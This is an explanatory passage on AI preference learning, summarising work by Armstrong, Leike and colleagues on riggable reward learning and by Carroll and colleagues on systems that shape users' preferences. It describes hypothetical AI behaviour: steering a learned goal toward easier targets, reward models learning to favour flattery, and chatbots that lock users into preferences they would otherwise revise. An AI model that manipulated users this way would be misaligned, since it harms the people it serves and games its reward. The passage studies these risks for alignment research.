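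Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn their goal while already acting on it. They call a learning process unriggable if the system cannot steer it towards goals that are easier to achieve. A stronger property, uninfluenceability, requires the system to learn its goal by learning facts about the world. In preference learning, those facts would most naturally be the preferences people had before the system started to affect them. But if people form a preference only while answering, there may be no earlier preference for the system to learn.

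When all the answers are collected before the policy exists, the policy cannot influence them and gains nothing by trying to change later ones. The data may still reward manipulation, though. If labellers preferred flattering replies, a reward model trained on their answers will learn to favour flattery.

Fixed data also preserve people's first reactions, including ones they would later reject. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences might keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have begun to question them. Collecting new answers later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have kept him from changing his mind.

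A system trained on people's initial preferences can still change those preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, which would make him want to stop.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such systems, and each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows the system to act only in ways that every possible version of the person would find at least as good as having no system. Sometimes this allows a useful compromise. For example, if someone wanted short explanations before the questions and long ones afterwards, a short reply with an offer of more detail might suit both versions. But in many harder cases, the only permitted action is to do nothing.

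When live questioning changes a person's answer, a developer could instead show them the old and new answers a week later and ask which should count. This takes one extra question per changed answer and lets the person reject a change they regret. But any lasting influence from the questioning will affect this choice too.
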